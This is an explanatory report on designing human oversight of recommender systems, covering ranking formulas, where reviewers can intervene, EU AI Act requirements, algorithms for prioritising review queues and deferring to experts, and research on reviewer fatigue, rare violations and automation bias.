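# Designing human oversight of recommender systems that stays effective over time

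## How recommender systems work and where people oversee them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. The items may be videos, posts, products, job advertisements or lessons. On a large service, a chain of statistical models and fixed rules, rather than a person, selects a few items out of millions each time someone opens the app, and the selection differs from user to user.

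*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence its operation or its effects. In a recommender system, reviewers do this work. A reviewer is anyone who judges items, whole feeds or proposed changes to the system, and whose judgement can alter what the system recommends.

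### The recommendation pipeline

The Mozilla Foundation's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* describes a recommender system as a series of machine learning models and rules that find and filter possible content, rank it and assemble the final list. A video service, for example, has far too many videos to score each one carefully, so it first uses methods that need little computation to select perhaps a thousand candidates. These include new videos from accounts the user follows, some that resemble what the user watched last week and some that are popular nearby.

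A ranking model then predicts how this user would behave towards each candidate. It estimates engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. The system combines these predictions into one number. In its simplest form the calculation is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + wₙ · pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and each p is the model's prediction for one kind of behaviour. Each w is a weight that staff choose to express how much that behaviour should count. A weight can be negative, such as the one on the predicted chance that the user will report the video. Real services may use more complex formulas, and outsiders seldom see them. Mozilla complains that the public knows little about what the component models optimise for.

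Suppose a service gives 1 point for each expected minute of watching, 5 points for a like and 20 for a share. The table shows the scores of three candidates for one user under those weights, and after staff cut the weight on shares from 20 to 5.

| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Score, share weight 20 | Score, share weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity rumour | 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 5.40 | 4.20 |
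| Cooking lesson | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.70 | 4.55 |
| Friend's holiday clip | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.40 | 3.10 |

With the first set of weights, the rumour scores 3.5 + (5 × 0.06) + (20 × 0.08) = 5.4 and ranks first. With the second set, it ranks below the cooking lesson. The videos and the user are the same in both cases, and nobody has judged whether the rumour is true. Changing one weight changed the order, and it would do the same for every user with similar predictions.

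Filtering rules then remove videos that the user has already seen, that are unsuitable for the user's age, or that reviewers have excluded. Many services also filter before scoring to save computation. Some rules only move an item down the list. Mozilla describes demotion policies that limit the spread of content that comes close to breaking a platform's rules, and objects that platforms generally tell people when they remove content but not when they demote it. A stricter measure, holding back, leaves an item on the service but keeps it out of recommendations until a reviewer has judged it.

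The user now sees the list, and the service logs that they watched the rumour for forty seconds, skipped another video, and liked the holiday clip. Those logs become training data for the next version of the ranking model. A video that nobody saw leaves no log, so each version's rankings limit the data available to train the next version.

### Six points at which people can act

People can intervene at six points in and around this pipeline. They differ most in how far a single decision reaches.

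| Point | What people decide | Reach of one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Whether an example is harmful, misleading or acceptable | Slight on its own; together, labels affect every item the retrained model scores |
| Eligibility of items | Whether a video may appear in recommendations | One video, for all users |
| Launch review | Whether a new model, weight or rule may go live | Potentially every recommendation |
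| Live monitoring | Whether a measurement signals trouble, and whether to reverse a change | Everyone the fault affects |
| Appeals | Whether an earlier decision against a video or account was wrong | One video or account |
| Outside inspection | Whether the service as a whole meets the law or its own promises | The company's rules and practices, usually slowly |

Most public debate about moderation concerns eligibility and appeals, where a person looks at a particular video. The weight change in the example would not have gone through either step. People could have examined it beforehand only in launch review, and could have noticed its effects later only through live monitoring or outside inspection.

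Outside inspectors depend heavily on what a company lets them see. Mozilla wants independent auditors and vetted researchers to have technical documentation, internal policies on demotion, and tools for running test recommendations. Without such access, researchers set up artificial accounts or collect data from volunteers, often risking legal action from the platforms.

Three common phrases describe a person's role in relation to an automated system, though writers use them loosely. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until they decide. For example, a reviewer who judges a held-back video is in the loop for that video. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in, as in live monitoring. Reviewing appeals is also on the loop, since the reviewer corrects a decision that has already taken effect. A person is "over the loop" when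 they set the system's goals and limits, or judge the system as a whole, as outside inspectors do.

Labelling and launch review are harder to classify. A labeller is in the loop for training, but the system then makes recommendations without the labeller's approval. A launch reviewer decides whether a proposed change goes ahead but doesn't approve individual recommendations, so the reviewer is in the loop for changes and over the loop for the feed. A company's claim to keep "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the company specifies which process the human is part of.

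### What makes oversight effective

Oversight can fail even with a person at one of these points. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, collects cases in which people had formal power to intervene but could not really use it. In one case, Polish employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

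Sterz and colleagues offer a way to diagnose such failures. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from this four conditions that a person must meet to achieve it.

The first is causal power, which means the person must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. A reviewer who can exclude a video but cannot change the weights in the formula that promoted it has causal power only over the video.

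Epistemic access, the second condition, means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The knowledge does not have to be perfect. Someone judging a single clip may know enough about that clip but not know that the same viewer saw forty similar ones that evening.

The person also needs self-control, meaning the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention must wander. Content moderation brings other strains. The EDPS describes subcontracted moderators who have seconds to judge each flagged item and who look at graphic violence and child abuse material, often without mental health support.

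The last requirement is fitting intentions. The overseer must want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to the interests of users and others. Ill will can undermine this, but ordinary incentives may matter more. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 matched tax records against welfare claims and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many passed notices without proper review.

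Sterz and colleagues observe that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer, on their account, is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A reviewer who lacked the power or information to prevent a harm is therefore not to blame for failing to prevent it, even if doing so was part of the job. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it by measuring harm. They also deliberately leave open how much power and knowledge is "sufficient" for any given setting, since the amount varies.

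Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, build on those conditions and shift the focus from the individual to the organisation. They define oversight as a deliberate and often distributed activity, carried out by named people in assigned roles. They judge it effective if harms become less likely and less severe. By this standard, oversight of a service can fail even when a reviewer meets all four of the earlier conditions for every video in the day's queue, because the harm may lie in videos that never reached the queue.

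Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they monitor aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. An overseer who finds a problem too large for one layer can pass it to another. In a recommender system, eligibility decisions fit most naturally in the real-time layer. Launch review and much of live monitoring fit in the systemic layer, and legally required audits fit in the compliance layer.

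They also break the work into parts that a designer can check. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment and has acceptable drawbacks. A template turns these points into questions about a particular system. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps in an oversight plan, but it does not establish that organisations using it cause less harm, and none of the four cases was a content feed.

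People who oversee a feed have most of their useful power at the systemic layer, because a feed produces too many outputs, too quickly, for anyone to check each one first. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. That reasoning is persuasive for a welfare decision or a medical scan, but less so for a feed.

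### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe halt. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. These requirements closely match the conditions of power and knowledge, but none of them covers the overseer's incentives.

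These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same date for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

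Most content feeds will stay outside Article 14 even then. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and recommending entertainment or news is not among them. The nearest entry covers systems meant to influence elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret that entry by intended purpose, so a specialised recommender for targeting political advertisements should count as high-risk, but a general recommender that happens to carry political content should not, even though it may sway opinions.

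Recommender systems used in hiring and education can be high-risk under the draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act. A system that targets job advertisements by profiling people is always high-risk, because the choice of audience determines who learns of a vacancy, but a system that places advertisements purely according to a web page's content is not. A tool that a college uses to place students at a course level is high-risk, while learning software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises generally is not. Adding a human check does not by itself change a system's high-risk classification. The guidelines were still a draft for consultation in May 2026, so these classifications may change. However the AI Act classifies their feeds, the largest platforms have separate transparency and risk-management duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

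### The scale of the task

Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with a radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan. There is one scan and one patient, and the reading is right or wrong. A recommender system is harder to check because every user receives a different list, so there is no single output to review. Mozilla points out that personalisation makes it hard for outsiders to tell even which posts spread most widely. Harm can also build up from a sequence of acceptable items, as when a teenager sees one harmless dieting video after another for a month. The system also keeps changing through retraining and new weights and rules, so a check that was sound in March may no longer apply in June.

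Recommender systems also handle a very large number of items. To show the proportions, calculations throughout this report use an invented video service that receives 2 million new videos and makes 1 billion recommendations a day. Its 400 daily reviewers each judge 360 videos, or one a minute for six hours.

- Reviews per day: 400 × 360 = 144,000.
- Share of uploads that reviewers can judge: 144,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 7.2%.
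- Reviewers needed to judge every upload once: 2,000,000 ÷ 360 ≈ 5,560.
- Recommendations made for each review: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 144,000 ≈ 6,900.

Judging every upload would therefore take almost fourteen times the present staff. Even then, only one person would judge each video, nobody would be left to handle appeals, and the reviewers would learn nothing about the order in which people see the videos. Having a person check every recommendation at the same pace would take about 2.8 million reviewers, which is not feasible.

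Decisions at some of the six points also affect far more recommendations than decisions at others. If the day's recommendations all went to that day's uploads and were spread evenly, a decision on one video would affect 500 of them. A decision at launch review to change the weight on shares could affect all 1 billion, every day until someone reversed it. In practice, a few videos get a great many views and most get hardly any, so the 7.2% of uploads that reviewers can judge might account for most of what people watch or almost none of it, depending on which videos reach the reviewers.

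## Deciding what reviewers see when they cannot see everything

Software determines whether a suspicious item joins the review queue, the list of items waiting for a reviewer's decision, and how close to the front it goes. Together, these determine whether a person ever looks at the item. The software applies rules that staff have set, before anyone knows whether the item is harmful.

### From a report or flag to a decision

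Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe how the process worked at Facebook, their employer. When a user reports a post, or a classifier (a model trained to estimate whether a post breaks a rule) flags it, the system creates a "job", or reviewing task. The number of jobs can differ a lot from the number of posts. Two people who report the same post at different times create two jobs, and one report about a whole page can create a separate job for each of many posts on it.

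Software sorts the jobs into queues by language, region, type of content and suspected violation. One queue might hold possible hate speech from a single country. Reviewers can take only the jobs that match their skills. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks a group of queues, then a queue within that group, then its highest-priority job. The reviewer can clear the post, act against it or pass the job to someone else. Some jobs come back, for example when a video needs repeated checks and the software pauses the job and reopens it later. Turnaround time runs from when a job enters the queue to the final decision, including any handoffs and pauses.

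Meta, Facebook's parent company, kept the same basic approach. *How technology helps prioritize review*, which Meta updated in January 2022, describes software that routes content to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, then ranks it.

### The rule with two thresholds

The usual rule for filling the queue uses a classifier's score, say from 0 to 1. The system acts automatically on items above an upper threshold, leaves alone those below a lower one, and sends the rest to people. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar split, in which systems might remove content when a violation was nearly certain and would otherwise prioritise it for reviewers. The reasoning is that a person's judgement is most likely to change the outcome when the score is inconclusive.

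Suppose the invented video service sets its thresholds at 0.40 and 0.95, and 6.5% of its 2 million daily uploads score between them. That gives its 400 reviewers 130,000 jobs a day, and they can handle 144,000. During an election the number of jobs rises by a fifth, to 156,000, and the backlog grows by 12,000 a day until someone changes the thresholds or finds more staff. If 60 reviewers are ill, capacity falls to 122,400, which is too low even for an ordinary day. On a quiet day with 100,000 jobs, the reviewers could handle 44,000 more, but the rule still leaves a video with a score of 0.39 unreviewed.

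Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticise fixed thresholds for this reason and add another: an average may not show how much harm a wrong guess would do. Imagine that half of all street pranks do 1 unit of harm and half do 1 unit of good. Their average is zero, so they look ideal for review, and guessing loses 0.5 units per clip through avoidable errors. Among home remedies, 90% do 5 units of good and 10% do 20 units of harm. Their average is well above zero, so a threshold on the average would pass them all. Passing them does 2 units of avoidable harm per clip (0.1 × 20), four times the loss from guessing about pranks.

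### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that they spend handling items. High utilisation looks efficient, but it makes items wait. In the simplest model, one reviewer takes items in order, items arrive at random moments, and handling times vary randomly around an average. Queueing theory then gives:

mean time in the system = handling time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

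Counting both waiting and handling, a one-minute task takes an average of 10 minutes at 90% utilisation, 25 minutes at 96% and 100 minutes at 99%. At 100% the queue keeps growing.

Backlogs form because items arrive unevenly. Sometimes they come in clusters, and at other times the reviewer has nothing to do and can't save the idle minutes for later. The reviewer can only reduce a backlog in spare time. If each item takes a minute, ten extra items add ten minutes of work. A reviewer at 90% utilisation has six spare minutes an hour and needs about 100 minutes to catch up. At 99%, the reviewer has 36 spare seconds an hour and needs about 1,000 minutes, by which time more clusters will probably have arrived.

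Several reviewers who share a queue do much better, because an item waits only when all of them are busy. The standard formula for parallel servers gives these mean times for a one-minute task:

| Utilisation | One reviewer | Ten sharing a queue | 400 sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| 96% | 25 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| 99% | 100 minutes | 10.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

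The invented service's 400 reviewers could therefore work at 99% with hardly any wait, but only if each of them could judge every item. In practice, reviewers are divided by language and specialist skills. Forty separate teams of ten would each have the waiting times in the middle column. VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* reported, around 2020, that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers who together spoke more than 50 languages. An even split would give each language about 300 people, before any division by shift or subject, but the real split was probably uneven.

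A large pool of reviewers also gives little protection against a long surge. If an election leaves 10,000 items unreviewed, 400 reviewers at 99% utilisation can do 1,440 extra reviews a day and need a week to catch up. At 90% utilisation, they can do 14,400 and catch up within a day.

### Testing changes in a simulator

These formulas assume steady arrivals and enough staff, and according to Makhijani and colleagues Facebook had neither. A live experiment would have been hard to interpret, because reviewers work on several queues and a change to one affects the others. The researchers therefore built QUEST, a simulator that replays past work under different rules.

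Its inputs include past jobs, with their classifier scores, handling times, final decisions and routes between queues. They also include the views each post gained over time, the views models had predicted, reviewers' skills, and their login and logout times. Staff can resample this history to imitate a surge in reports or a shortage of people with a particular skill.

In one example, reviewers in Texas handled queue A while reviewers in India and the Philippines handled B and C. Managers considered moving queue B to Texas. In the simulation, this raised the work in Texas from 1,601 hours to 1,653, out of 1,660 available. Utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and average turnaround from 189 seconds to 1,343. Spare time fell from 59 hours to 7, or to about an eighth, so the one-reviewer formula would have predicted a similar jump in turnaround.

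The hours came from historical records, but the simulator produced the turnaround times. Makhijani and colleagues also warn that their plots use simulated data with disguised scales and show only the direction of an effect. The steep rise is consistent with queueing theory, but another service should not plan around these figures.

QUEST also measures "review value", the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. A simple version combines predicted views, severity and review time. Review value is a more useful target than the number of jobs closed, since reviewers can close many jobs by clearing harmless posts.

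### Admitting an item only when review is worth the delay

Lykouris and Weng replace fixed thresholds with a comparison. If nobody reviews a new video, the software will keep or exclude it according to the average for its type, and will sometimes be wrong. A review could avoid the expected loss from such errors over the period when people would still have watched the video. But the review also takes time that other videos need. Lykouris and Weng estimate this cost from the number of videos of the same type already waiting. A video joins the queue if:

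β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period without a review, ℓ is the number of periods the video keeps an audience, and Q is the number of videos of its type in the queue. The weight β sets how much avoidable loss justifies a place in the queue. They set β to 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.

For example, suppose two types of video, health claims and pranks, both keep an audience for 200 hours, so β = 1 ÷ √(2 × 200) = 0.05. A harmful video does one unit of harm an hour, and excluding a harmless one causes a loss of one unit an hour. If 40% of health claims and 10% of pranks are harmful, then without a review the software does best to keep both types. The expected loss is 0.4 units an hour for a health claim and 0.1 for a prank.

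- Health claims: 0.05 × 0.4 × 200 = 4, so a new one joins if four or fewer are waiting.
- Pranks: 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 1, so a new one joins if no more than one is waiting.

If the queue holds three health claims and two pranks, the next health claim joins it and the next prank stays up without review. Once a reviewer handles one of the pranks, another can join. Nobody has to reset a threshold when uploads surge or staff go home, because the rule adjusts to the length of the queue.

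When a reviewer is free, the algorithm multiplies each type's queue length by the speed at which reviewers handle that type, then gives the reviewer the oldest item of the type with the highest product. If reviewers handle pranks twice as fast as health claims, two waiting pranks (2 × 2 = 4) come before three waiting health claims (3 × 1 = 3).

Lykouris and Weng prove an upper limit on the algorithm's "regret", its average loss beyond that of an idealised benchmark that is given arrivals and staffing in advance and has its chosen items reviewed immediately. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest lifetime, so it about doubles if videos keep their audience four times as long. Regret can grow in direct proportion to the lifetime under a policy that reviews nothing or one that sends everything to people. In the second case, the queue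 lengthens until items reach a reviewer after their audience has gone.

The result describes how losses scale but omits constants that would matter to a real service. A simulation by Lykouris and Weng, which alternated between 4,000 periods with nine reviewers and 1,000 periods with two, gives some idea of the practical difference. Their algorithm's regret stayed close to zero, while five policies that ignored the length of the queue did much worse. One of those five already adjusted to the changing numbers of posts and reviewers, so knowing the staffing plan did not make up for ignoring the actual queue.

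### Why some reviews should go to learning

In the example, the software was given the figure that 40% of health claims are harmful. A real service has to estimate such figures from its reviewers' labels, and it gets labels only for the items it sends them. This is called the selective labels problem. One common approach is to assume that each type of item causes the highest loss consistent with the data. Poorly understood types then look worth reviewing until they have enough labels.

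Lykouris and Weng construct a case where this fails. Half of all text posts are harmful, and they keep their audience 96 times as long as videos do. Of the videos, 95% are harmful, but the software has no data showing this yet. Text posts arrive first and fill the queue. Because they last so long, they outrank videos even under the highest estimate of the videos' harm, and the text queue stays longer than the video queue. Reviewers almost certainly never see a video, so the software gets no data on videos and keeps them all.

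The remedy is a separate queue that holds at most one video. A video can enter it when the labels so far do not show whether videos of its type are harmful on average, and reviewers take it before anything else. The label improves the decision on every later video of the same type, even though reviewing that one video may prevent little harm. Once the labels show whether a type is harmful on average, its videos stop entering the separate queue, so the number of these reviews grows only with the logarithm of time. In a simulation over 100,000 periods, the original approach again reviewed no videos, while the version with the separate queue soon identified them as harmful.

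The proof assumes that each type's pattern of harm stays constant, and Lykouris and Weng leave changing patterns for later work. People who break the rules change their methods, so a real service would need to keep sampling types that already seemed well understood.

### Deferral to people in newer models

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer*, apply similar reasoning to a language model that answers questions and can pass any of them to a limited pool of experts. Each answer comes with a confidence level, and the system has to learn how often answers at that level are correct. The best policy passes a question on when the accuracy at its level is below:

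1 − (cost of one more deferral ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

Deferring a question to an expert takes the expert's time and delays later questions, so the loss from a deferral depends on the backlog. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10 units, and a deferral counts as 1 unit when the queue is empty and 4 when it is long. As the queue grows, the threshold below which the system defers an answer then falls from a 90% chance of being right to 60%. An answer with a 75% chance of being right goes to an expert when the queue is empty and straight to the user when it is long.

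Their algorithm assigns each confidence level an accuracy of zero until experts have checked some of its answers, and then uses a cautious lower estimate. With a plain average, a few lucky answers could make the accuracy look too high. The system would then stop deferring questions at that level and never collect the labels that could correct the mistake. In a test on 50,000 medical questions, accounting for the queue of deferred questions made no difference when experts finished each one before the next arrived, but it was essential once questions could pile up.

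*Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats the amount of automation as a further choice. In its model, spending more on a chatbot raises the chance that it resolves a task, and unresolved tasks join human queues. More spending therefore slows the arrival of work in those queues, and scheduling controls how quickly it leaves. For a video service, this suggests managers should plan classifiers and staffing together for each language. Otherwise they may pay for automation where reviewers have time to spare.

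### If reviewers are sometimes wrong

The guarantees for both deferral algorithms depend on experts or reviewers always giving the right answer. Lykouris and Weng name imperfect reviewers as an open problem, and their admission rule relies heavily on reviewers being right.

Suppose reviewers misjudge 10% of the items in the earlier example, harmful and harmless alike. Reviewing a health claim now cuts the hourly loss from 0.4 to 0.1, a gain of 0.3, and the limit on the queue falls from four to three. Reviewing a prank doesn't reduce the loss on average, because the software's guess to keep every prank is also wrong 10% of the time. If reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, reviewing pranks doubles the loss from them.

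Reviewer error matters most where violations are rare, unless each violation is very serious. If a harmful prank did 20 units of harm an hour, keeping every prank would cause an average loss of 2 units an hour. Reviewers with a 10% error rate would cut that loss to 0.29 units, with 0.20 from missed harm and 0.09 from wrong exclusions. Having three people judge each item would reduce mistakes, but it would also cut a service's capacity from 144,000 items a day to 48,000.

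### Which waiting item should go first

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three rules that platforms use to prioritize items for review. The first ranks items by the probability that they violate the platform's policies. The second multiplies that probability by the item's recent views, and the third multiplies it by the item's predicted remaining views. The third seems the most sensible, since it estimates the harm that a review could still prevent.

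They show that it can still waste reviews. In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and reviewers can judge only one item per period. A text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in all. A video does 3 units in its first period. After that, it is equally likely to do no more harm or to go viral and do 6 units in each of the next four periods. The video's expected harm is 15, so reviewers always judge it first, and every text post does its full 10 units.

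Suppose the reviewers instead wait one period to see which videos go viral. Every video then does its first 3 units of harm, but half of them need no review. That leaves time to stop half the text posts as soon as they arrive. Average harm per period falls from 10 units to 8 (3 + half of 10).

The practical version of their method puts a cap on predicted views:

priority = probability of violation × (views in the last period + predicted value of remaining views, counting no more than the cap)

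A video with a 1% chance of getting a million more views, and otherwise none, has 10,000 expected views. Capping the count at 20,000 views reduces that to 200, so the video ranks below an equally suspicious one that is sure to get 5,000. If the first video does take off, it moves up the ranking. This works only if the software updates its rankings quickly and a reviewer is free soon afterwards, since the video keeps collecting views in the meantime.

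In simulations, the capped rule matched the existing rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. For the invented service, that would save the work of 44 to 80 of its 400 reviewers. Gocmen and colleagues used real viewing histories of YouTube videos but generated the probabilities of violation at random, so a live service might save less.

All the rules based on views treat viewing a mild insult as no less harmful than viewing a call to violence. In 2020, Facebook named severity as a ranking factor alongside virality and the likelihood of a violation, and Meta lists the same three. The table scores three videos using a simple formula for review value: predicted views × probability of violation × severity ÷ review minutes.

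| Video | Predicted views | Probability of violation | Severity weight | Review minutes | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity rumour | 200,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Investment scam | 40,000 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Threat to a named family, in a small language | 600 | 0.60 | 500 | 3 | 60,000 |

Ranking by review value puts the threat first, while ranking by predicted views would put it last. But if staff set the severity weight at 100 instead of 500, the threat scores 12,000 and falls behind the scam. Staff cannot determine the right weight from data on views. Multiplying by views may also be the wrong way to score a threat, since it takes only one viewer to act on it.

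Small languages have a further disadvantage, because their videos have small audiences and few reviewers can judge them. Even large languages can have too few reviewers. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label them. Classifiers could not reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, but they ranked tweets well enough that about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2% of scores. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which tweets reviewers should see.

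Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers working down a list ordered by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the platform's reported staffing, this prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate on average across six languages. English, French and German users benefited noticeably, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. The differences came from tweet volume, classifier quality and a distribution of staff that matched neither. Better ranking within the Arabic queue could not have made up for so few reviewers.

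In practice, the platform showed no sign of prioritizing removals by severity or reach. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Violent tweets were no more likely to be gone than the rest, and tweets with high engagement were, if anything, less likely to be. Because hateful tweets are rare, the comparison by severity could have detected only a large difference.

Under a strict ranking, a queue can go unreviewed if its reviewers are also eligible for a more important one. One safeguard is to reserve some reviews for such queues. Makhijani and colleagues simulated 51 queues in three groups, with most of the valuable work in groups A and C. They compared a strict order of A, B, C with a split that gave 60% of reviewers' requests to A and C together and 40% to B. When reviewers were scarce, the strict order produced more review value because nearly all the work went to A. With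 more reviewers, the split did better because valuable jobs in C no longer had to wait for B to empty.

They also tested a formula that raised the priority of posts about civic affairs, health and Covid-19. A moderate boost achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of those topics, with only a modest loss elsewhere. Another of their formulas adds points for time spent waiting, so that an item with a low score eventually reaches the front of the queue.

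If the invented service reserved 5% of its reviews for small languages and severe threats, 20 reviewers would handle 7,200 items a day regardless of what was going viral elsewhere. But those reviewers would work in small teams, where waiting times climb soonest as workload rises, so they would need more spare time than the main pool. A manager who judged every team by its utilisation would be tempted to cut that spare time.

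## Keeping human reviewers accurate over months and years

A reviewer's error rate can change during a shift, with the mix of videos in the queue, and over years in the job. If a service trains reviewers well but never tests them again, its managers won't know how many violations those reviewers miss months later. Most of the evidence on why accuracy falls comes from laboratories and other jobs, such as reading breast X-rays. The studies of working moderators described below measured the moderators' health, not their accuracy.

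### Attention over a long shift

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it jumped two steps instead of the usual one. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews later research.

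Researchers still disagree about the cause. Observers may get worse at telling a double jump from a single one, want stronger evidence before reporting a double jump, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate point out that lapses in looking produce much the same data as the other two causes combined.

Experts do not always become less accurate the longer they work without a break. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) followed 360 experts in English breast screening as they read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. Cancer detection did not fall, even after an expert had read mammograms from 200 women without a break. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24% because the experts raised fewer false alarms. However, an earlier Norwegian study found that cancer detection fell by about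 5% over the first 100 cases.

The English experts set their own pace and took breaks when they chose, which Mackworth's observers could not do. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite an airport security trial in which screeners who worked for up to an hour, and could stop when they liked, spotted as many simulated threats as colleagues on the usual 20-minute limit. This favours letting a video service's reviewers pause when they need to, rather than relying only on fixed breaks.

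### Rare violations

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless videos. The table follows 1,000 videos through two queues.

| | A fifth of videos violate | One in a hundred violates |
|---|---|---|
| Violating videos | 200 | 10 |
| Violations caught | 180 | 9 |
| Harmless videos wrongly flagged | 40 | 49.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 180 ÷ 220 = 82% | 9 ÷ 58.5 = 15% |

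The reviewer is equally skilled in both queues, but a manager who looked only at how many flags were wrong would conclude that the reviewer was careless in the second.

People also change how they judge when targets become rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that established this effect, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People remained about as able to tell targets from other items, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one. This shift was not reliably smaller in radiologists and security officers than in novices. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the average shift is probably too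 high.

This shift can make a reviewer look better. Suppose the reviewer of the second queue becomes more cautious about flagging, and now catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless videos. The share of flags that are correct rises from 15% to 41%, but the reviewer misses three times as many violations.

People's tendency to miss rare targets grows when they are told after every item whether they were right, according to Caruso and colleagues. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that a harmless item was harmless. Without feedback, the opposite can happen when people sort items into a category with a vague boundary. As clear examples become scarce, people start to include milder ones. A team that reviews insults might therefore grow stricter as insults become rarer in its queue, though the experiments did not test moderators.

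### Relying on the machine and losing practice

A reviewer who sees a classifier's score may accept it even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this automation bias with anchoring, people's tendency to agree with a machine's answer more often if they see it before forming their own. For example, a reviewer working without scores might catch 90 of 100 violating videos that the classifier has given misleadingly low scores. If the reviewer sees and trusts the scores, and so doesn't look properly at a third of the videos, the number caught falls to 60.

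The obvious remedy is to have reviewers judge each item before they see the score, then let them revise their answer. If the software records both answers, staff can count how often reviewers corrected a mistake after seeing the score and how often they made one. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position but do not estimate the size of the bias, so a service would need to run its own trial, for example by hiding the score on a random half of items. Even with the score hidden, reviewers know that the item is in the queue, which suggests that a person or a system found it suspicious.

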